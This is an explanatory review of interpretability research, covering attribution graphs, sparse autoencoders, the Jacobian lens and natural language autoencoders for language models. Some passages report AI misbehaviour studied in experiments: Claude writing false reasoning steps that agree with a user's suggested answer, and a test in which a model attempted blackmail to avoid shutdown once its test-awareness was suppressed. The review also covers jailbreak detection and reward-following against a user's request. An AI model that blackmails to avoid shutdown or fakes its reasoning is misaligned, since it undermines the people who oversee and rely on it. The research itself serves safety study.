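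Gross and colleagues simplified three tables of weights separately and then multiplied them together. Each simplification was nearly right, but the worst-case bound on the product's error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, failing to prove an explanation is only weak evidence against it, though a successful proof is still strong evidence for it.

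### Proofs about addition and its relatives

Yip and colleagues used the method on the part of modular addition that Nanda and colleagues had left open. In Pizza networks, they found that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the total area is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), the score that step 3 needs. From this they derived a limit on the neuron layer's error that can be computed in one pass over the neurons, without checking every pair. In their main network the limit was 48% to 70% of the size of the correct value, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. A limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures part of what the neurons compute, but this limit is far above the actual error. This is partly because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and Yip and colleagues had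 no quick way to prove that these errors offset each other.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to test rival explanations of the same kind of network. The networks learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had proposed two conflicting algorithms for how such networks do this, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound on accuracy from either. Their own explanation, which combines elements of both, gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the others, a low bound could mean that the network works differently or that the proof is too loose.

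### Attempts on larger models

Nobody has yet produced a useful proof of this kind for a whole language model. One obstacle is that people have to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that covers many layers. On a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories, the resulting bound was useless for the whole model, but bounds for a single neuron layer carried some information. Part of the error came from interactions, meaning several learned features acting on the same neuron. After the researchers trained the crosscoder to avoid these interactions, keeping only the strongest learned feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of the layer's performance, up from 10%.

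Other work from 2026 gives weaker guarantees, which hold only near particular inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in image models that provably agree with the full model throughout a region of similar inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does something comparable for attention weights.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the simpler networks, including sparse autoencoders, that researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model. For five models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 2B, they calculated how far a stand-in could differ from the original when synonyms replaced words in a sentence. They did this one layer at a time because the checking software cannot yet handle a full model. In GPT-2 the possible difference was larger in later layers. Retraining one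 of its sparse autoencoders with the check built in cut the proven limit on this difference by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest learned features were certain to survive a change of wording. Some of that instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

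## Tracing the steps from prompt to answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents diagrams, called attribution graphs, of the steps between a prompt and an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Each graph covers a single prompt. Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation of modular addition on every possible input, but nobody can do that for a commercial language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

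The boxes in these diagrams stand for learned features rather than neurons or attention heads, because the team considered most neurons too polysemantic to interpret. Finding these features requires a second network.

### Sparse autoencoders

The simplest such network is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list a, called the code, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations from the code:

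a = ReLU(E x + b)

rebuilt x = D a

E and D are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in the code is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. The rebuilt list is therefore a sum of a few directions, each scaled by its entry. For the five concepts arranged like the spokes of a wheel, a good code would have five entries, and only one would be above zero for the "dog" input.

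Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = (squared difference between x and rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the code's entries)

The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards short descriptions. Suppose two learned features have perpendicular directions, and an input measures 3 along the first and 0.4 along the second. The best entry for each is its measurement minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2 the code is 2.9 and 0.3. With λ = 1 it is 2.5 and 0, so the description is shorter but omits the weaker concept and understates the stronger one. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a design that reduces this shrinkage by deciding separately whether a learned feature is active and how strongly.

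Training does not specify which concepts to look for, so researchers label the learned features afterwards from the texts that activate them, as they do with neurons.

### Transcoders and the replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the next layer computes with them. To describe that computation, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders. A transcoder takes the input to a neuron layer and predicts the layer's output, again using only a few active learned features, so it can replace the layer.

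Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each learned feature reads the running list at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that neuron layer and all later ones:

activations at layer n = JumpReLU(E(n) × running list at layer n)

predicted output of layer n = D(1→n) × activations at layer 1 + … + D(n→n) × activations at layer n

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss again adds a sparsity penalty to the prediction error, but each learned feature's share of the penalty levels off as its activation grows. The penalty therefore approximates the number of active learned features, and it shrinks strong activations less than a penalty that kept growing would.

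The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million learned features, of which about 235 were active on an average word fragment. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training such a transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

The features of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers at once, which makes the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven learned features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder put them all in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the model if the model builds up the signal layer by layer.

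Ameisen and colleagues also compared learned features with raw neurons, counting only neurons that fired strongly. The features did much better on all their measures, including automated interpretability scores. This is evidence against Cammarata's later claim that neurons are already clean, although his audits used different models and criteria.

Substituting the transcoder for every neuron layer gives a replacement model that keeps the original attention heads. The team tested this on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement chose the same next word fragment as the original 50% of the time, so explaining the replacement falls well short of explaining the original.

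To close the gap, the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the neuron layer's true output and the predicted output. They also fix the attention weights, and the factors that rescale each layer's input, at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Because the method guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

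### From millions of links to a readable graph

An attribution graph has a node for each active learned feature, each word fragment in the prompt, each error term and each likely output. Fixing the attention weights makes the link between any two nodes a simple multiplication:

link from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight of a link from s to t sums the contributions of every route between them, whether direct or through attention heads. The weights of the links into a learned feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total exceeds its threshold.

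In an invented example, a learned feature that makes the model more likely to produce "Austin" is active only when its total input exceeds 4. It receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and −0.5 from an error term, so its total is 4.5 and it is active. Without "Texas" the total would be 1.5, and without "say a capital" it would be 2.5, so the feature needs both. The link values of 3 and 2 don't show this, because they look like separate contributions.

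Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the links and rescale the links entering each node to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its links, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If "say Austin" supplies 0.5 of the output's input and "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say Austin", that path has a strength of 0.3. If "Texas" also supplies 0.1 of the output's input directly, its influence is 0.4.

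The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then drop the weakest links between them. This removes roughly 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the links. They then inspect what is left, label the learned features and group similar ones by hand. Each box in the published diagrams is one of these groups.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then its capital.

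In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", the word "capital" activates "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" also links directly to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer route in the original model by setting groups of learned features to negative multiples of their normal activations. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but left the "say a capital" group almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group made the model produce words that were not capitals.

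They then traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of learned features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps with other places worked, though places that were not US states sometimes needed stronger activation.

The swap is the best evidence, because a crude disturbance might have stopped the model from saying "Austin" but would have been unlikely to make it say the capital that the explanation predicted. The effects on other boxes in the graph are weaker evidence. The method holds earlier layers fixed during an intervention, so some of these effects agree with the graph automatically. The researchers also typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, though they chose the labels and groups before measuring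 anything. The experiment shows that the model can use an intermediate "Texas" step, but not how much the answer normally depends on it, since the model also has the direct route.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how the model adds two-digit numbers. They recorded each learned feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they knew exactly when each feature was active on this task.

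For 36 + 59, the graph has two main routes that run in parallel:

- One estimates the size of the answer. It combines "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92".
- The other finds the last digit. It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5".

Together they single out 95. There was also a route of intermediate precision.

The step that combines the two last digits works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A network of this type needs such a step because a learned feature adds separate contributions from the two numbers before it applies its threshold. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

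Suppressing "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, as if it had kept the rough size and worked out the last digit from 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning, using 6 + 6, predicts 92. The routes for rough size and last digit are clearly separate, but this explanation doesn't exactly predict the model's answers.

The same table entry also helped the model predict the year 1995 in an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This supports the label, since nothing in the passage looks like a sum.

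When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same parallel routes. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do sums through a different part of its training. The model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it got the answer.

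Exactly how the model adds numbers internally is less certain. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them by something like the Clock algorithm. A transcoder would probably split such circles into many small lookup-table entries. Neither account includes carrying the 1, so the model's description of its method matches neither.

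A more troubling mismatch appeared when the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, which it cannot do directly, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, but the graph showed that it got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the written steps consistently led to the new one. The suggestion did not change the result for the square root of 0.64, which the model could compute. Changing the suggestion needs no access to the model's activations, and I think it is stronger evidence than the graph, although the graph shows how the model produced the false step.

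### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The researchers call these cases existence proofs, meaning they are evidence that a mechanism occurs in some contexts but not that it is common.

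The error terms roughly measure what the graph leaves out. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to words in the prompt, and the other 39% began at error terms. Error terms can make up a much larger share on unusual text. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

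A complete graph can also misrepresent how the original model works. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In a narrower test, the influence of one learned feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing experiments but cannot replace them.

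Because the graphs hold attention weights fixed, they don't explain why a head attends to one word and not another. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended there because "Aunt" came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. GPT-2's name circuit would pose the same problem, since its inhibition heads work by changing where later heads attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs four months later to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of learned features.

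The graphs also omit inactive learned features, although a mechanism may depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has learned features for being unable to answer, which are active by default until familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers have to know what suppressed these features, but the ordinary graph does not include them.

Learned features are often narrower than the concepts people want to study. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and looked for a learned feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders tended to learn even narrower features. The researchers therefore group features by hand, which takes time and makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism. They also made many labelling mistakes when they relied on example texts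 alone, such as mistaking the table entry for 6 + 9 for a general "ends in 5" feature.

Each graph explains one prompt, and a person needs a few hours to read it even when the prompt has only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Lindsey and colleagues also warn against relying on the method for safety checks. Finding nothing wrong with a model is only very weak evidence that it is safe, because there is a good chance that the method missed the problem.

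### Do sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks?

In the same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a discouraging result about the tools underlying this work. They tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a task that people outside interpretability care about.

Classifiers were trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters. A probe on the model's ordinary activations scored 0.999 on the test prompts. The score is the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

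A probe that used a single learned feature could not fit even the training prompts. A probe that used about 20 fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on new ones. The team had expected it to do better there, because a probe with only a few features has less room to pick up accidental patterns. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap between the two probes. A probe on the rebuilt activations also did worse on the new prompts, by 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

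A learned feature for question marks did help the researchers find a flaw in an early version of the test. The feature separated the two groups of prompts very well because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers fixed the flaw before training the final probes, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect such flaws too. They also found little advantage for sparse autoencoders in other probing tasks.

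Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful but unlikely to transform the field, and they gave basic research on them a lower priority. They had similar doubts about transcoders.

Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that the experiment tested the wrong claim. Even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise any better. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision rested on this failure and several others. The size of the gap also mattered, because it suggested that the autoencoder had not found the concept of harmful intent at all.

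I agree with Marks about what the experiment isolates and with the team about what to use. The simple probe was better at spotting a known problem when labelled examples were available, and it required much less computation.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. They argue that sparse autoencoders may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones, and that this difference separates the negative results from the positive ones.

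In one good example of discovery, Anthropic's researchers found evidence that Claude plans its rhymes in advance, although they had set out to show that it did not. Before the model began the second line of a couplet, learned features for candidate rhyme words, such as "rabbit", were already active. When the researchers activated a different word's learned features at that point in 25 poems, the new line ended with that word 70% of the time. A probe for planned rhymes might have found the same thing, but someone would first have had to think of training one.

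Researchers who use sparse autoencoders to discover a model's features don't know which ones they have missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but this result is a reason not to treat an autoencoder's dictionary as a complete list of a model's concepts.

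### Replications and current use

Other groups soon repeated the circuit tracing on open models. A joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode describes a graph for a Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, with the same intermediate "Texas" step and the same shortcuts. This is useful support because the model is from a different company, although some of the report's authors had developed the original method.

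Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Some learned features in the graph acted as sensible rules of thumb. One, for example, was active only for years ending in numbers close to 11 and favoured larger numbers. Another favoured even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. The graph differed somewhat from the circuit that earlier researchers had found for the same behaviour.

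The joint report calls attribution graphs "execution traces" because each shows how a model handled one input, not the general algorithm. It confirms that error terms often block tracing altogether. The tools have nevertheless become much easier to use. *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, builds the graphs for several open models, and users of the public website Neuronpedia had made more than 7,000 of them by the time of the report. By May 2026, Neuronpedia (2026) had added circuit tracing that includes attention.

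Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders in its safety work. According to its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), researchers usually start from a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the learned features that were active. They then use these features to monitor other transcripts or to build attribution graphs. The main obstacle is that even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations, many of them related to grammar or particular words.

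One remedy Anthropic is testing is to average the activations over a whole message before passing them to the autoencoder. In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version's concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged version's description of a message 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right message from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged version and 95% with the ordinary one. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

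## Reading concepts that a model holds but does not write

Attribution graphs require a second network and hours of reading. A lens is a much simpler tool that turns the activations at one point in a language model into a list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens and tested it on several of Anthropic's Claude models. The paper argues that these models keep a small set of word-like patterns that they can report on and reason with, and that most other processing bypasses this set.

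### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The older logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post by a writer called nostalgebraist. A transformer's last step multiplies the final running list by a fixed table of weights, W, to get one logit per word fragment. The logit lens applies that step to the running list h at an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist:

logit lens: scores = W × normalise(h)

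"Normalise" is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. The method works well near the end of a network. In earlier layers, a direction may not yet mean what it will mean at the end, and the word lists are often hard to interpret.

The Jacobian lens estimates what the remaining layers would do. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry gives how fast one number in the final list would change if one number in the earlier list changed slightly. Gurnee and colleagues compute such tables for a thousand prompts of ordinary text, covering the effect of each position on itself and on every later position. They average them into one table, J, per layer:

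Jacobian lens: scores = W × normalise(J × h)

The top-scoring words are those that h, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to write, now or later. If J is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

Averaging over contexts can cancel out an effect that depends on the context. Suppose the activation h has two numbers. In one context, the "spider" logit rises by 2 for each unit of the first number and by 3 for each unit of the second. In another, it rises by 2 for each unit of the first and falls by 3 for each unit of the second. The second number's effects cancel, so the average, which is the lens vector for "spider", is (2, 0). Ignoring the rescaling, an activation of (1.5, 4) gets a "spider" score of 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 4 = 3.

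### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens lists it in the middle layers. A probe could also have detected the concept, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses it. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each activation contained and swapped the two amounts. For example, an activation with 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 and 5, and everything perpendicular to the two vectors would stay the same. After the swap, the model answered "6".

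They repeated this on 50 two-step factual questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The swap might instead have edited the answer directly, because the "spider" vector might contain a little of "8" and the "ant" vector a little of "6". If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". But across the two-step questions, swaps of the unspoken concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which counts against this explanation for Claude.

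### A small share of the activation

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all sums of a few lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. They number the layers from 0 to 100. Between about layers 38 and 92, the lens lists contain words for abstract concepts that persist over several words of text. In earlier layers the lists are mostly unreadable, and in later layers they mainly predict the next word.

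Inside this band, the J-space never explained more than 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions did. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the directions favoured by the averaging can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variation. The small share is therefore a property of these models, not a consequence of how the lens works.

To find out whether this small part is special, the researchers derived a direction for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and the remainder. In one test, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The other test used two-step questions like the one about spiders.

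| What the researchers swapped | Replacement among the top five answers (naming test) | Answer matched the replacement (two-step test) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part held about 6–7% of the direction's variance in the first test and 10–15% in the second. In the naming test, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, so the result shows which directions matter, not how much effect the J-space part has at its natural strength. The 28% in the second test fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space values at their normal level, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space in later layers.

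The model also has some control over these patterns. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word in the lens list in the middle of the word "crookedly". When it was told to work out 3² − 2, the list included "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Without an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned.

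A model can use the same concept for several tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that replacing the concept "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The method is less reliable than this example suggests. Across 16 kinds of question, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose lens vectors were only weakly active before the swap.

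### What the model can do without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" inside the model while it read the question. When asked which language the passage was in, it answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

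The model's handling of line length shows the same division. It can continue a passage and break each line at about the right column without any numbers appearing in the lens lists. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared there. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed that answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks.

The researchers then removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. The quality of summaries, translations, sonnets and trivia answers fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems dropped much less when the model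 wrote out its steps, perhaps because the written steps stored the intermediate results.

The researchers interpret this as a split between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. But most of the unaffected tasks let the model choose from options or copy from a passage, while most of the damaged ones required it to write new text. Lens vectors are by definition directions that lead to words later in the output, and the researchers kept only the vectors for the most likely next words. Removing the rest may therefore have disrupted writing as well as reasoning. The Spanish and line-length experiments are better evidence for the split, because both kinds of task used the same information and each swap was narrow.

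Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define "automatic" processing as whatever does not need it, but then the claim that automatic processing does not need the J-space would be true by definition. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an exception to the general pattern. The model's acceptance rate on one task was 46.7%, and swapping the J-space part of an activation left it at 45.0–46.7%. Swapping the rest reduced it to zero, while a random change of the same size reduced it only to 35%.

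### A reproduction on an open model

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, worked with two junior researchers to build a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from just 25 short prompts.

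| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Naming an item after a swap | weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | present but less clean |
| Concepts shared between languages | reproduced |
| Two-step facts | swaps worked, but swapping the answer directly worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic steps | failed |

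The two-step result matters most because the timing of the swaps ruled out the less interesting explanation in Claude. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, which a fixed direction may connect. He thinks the failures on rhymes and arithmetic could come from experimenter error or a weaker model. The reproduction supports the claims about reading concepts better than the claims about reasoning with them.

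Nanda was nevertheless persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He found the arithmetic result in Claude especially convincing. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers, and a check that did not use the lens identified the same layers. He declined to judge whether this memory resembles a workspace in the brain.

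Nanda expects many false positives and thinks the lens is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He is most sceptical of an experiment in which an AI system could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5. The model then stated in 3% of runs, instead of 71%, that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Nanda points out that the edit may only have stopped the model from writing those words. Since a model's own text affects what it does next, the experiment cannot show whether the model's assessment of the scenario changed or just its vocabulary.

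### The comparison with the brain

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop the theory behind the paper's title. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a small amount of selected information enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. The theory concerns conscious access in people, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences.

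Dehaene and Naccache accept several of the parallels, namely that the J-space is reportable and limited, that many parts of the network use it, and that routine processing happens outside it. They doubted that the first draft had shown all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. They also note that 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, that the J-space has no dedicated neurons, and that a transformer lacks the loops that sustain activity in the brain.

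Later drafts addressed the first two points. Gurnee and colleagues fed the model a blend of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activation shifted smoothly with the blend, but from about layer 38 it jumped to one country or the other. This measurement did not use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at that depth. When the model read lists of unrelated words in another test, about six of them were present in the J-space at a time, with one or two in any single layer. The figure of 25 counts several related words for one idea.

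Dehaene and Naccache consider it unclear whether these limits resemble human ones. They reviewed the comparison as experts, but wrote their review in discussion with Anthropic's team and did not rerun any experiments.

### Other models and missing relations

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), adding a word's lens vector halfway through the network made that word the model's top choice for 92–100% of the words tested, in 18 of 19 open models. This confirms that the vectors push the output in the expected direction, but it doesn't show that the models reason with them.

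*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, found that the logit lens predicted the next word better than the Jacobian lens in all 11 layers tested of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens is not meant for this task, and Gurnee and colleagues report that it does it badly until the last few layers. The post's second test is stronger evidence against the Jacobian lens, which also did worse at predicting words one to five places further on. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the result may not extend to other models.

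The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single word fragment. Nanda's team found an example in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes Chinese fragments that carry more meaning than English ones. The lens showed a fragment that means "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences, and pushing the activations away from it and three similar fragments made the model worse at recognising puns. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer phrases.

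A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "The user deceives the assistant" and "the assistant deceives the user" could produce the same list, although a safety monitor would need to tell them apart. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) found that the lens detects what the model reports about who plays which role, but not the underlying links between concepts and roles.

### Descriptions in whole sentences

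Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published two months before the Jacobian lens, can express such relations because they describe an activation in sentences. They take much more computation, since each one requires training two language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start both models as copies of the model under study:

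- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description.
- The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing the activation, and tries to produce the original list of numbers.

The training signal is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Suppose the original activation is (0.6, 0.8). A description that leads the reconstructor to (0.6, 0.7) gives an error of 0.01, while one that leads it to (0.8, 0.6) gives an error of 0.08. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately.

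This signal does not reward clear or true sentences. Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the models accounted for 30–40% of the variance in activations, and full training raised this to 60–80%.

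Editing a description can change what the model does. At the end of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The next line then ended with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" about half the time.

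The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might have just promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem by using a system prompt that showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description increased the share of odd answers more than a random change did. Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a sentence into a meaningful direction, but they give less support to the other claims in the original description.

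### Detecting a fluent but false description

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. If a verbalizer wrote "cat" whenever the text was about dogs, and a reconstructor had learned to turn "cat" into the activation for dogs, the reconstruction would be perfect even though every description was wrong.

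*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The descriptions it produced were good enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the text the model read and found that a substantial share of the claims were false. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more reliable.

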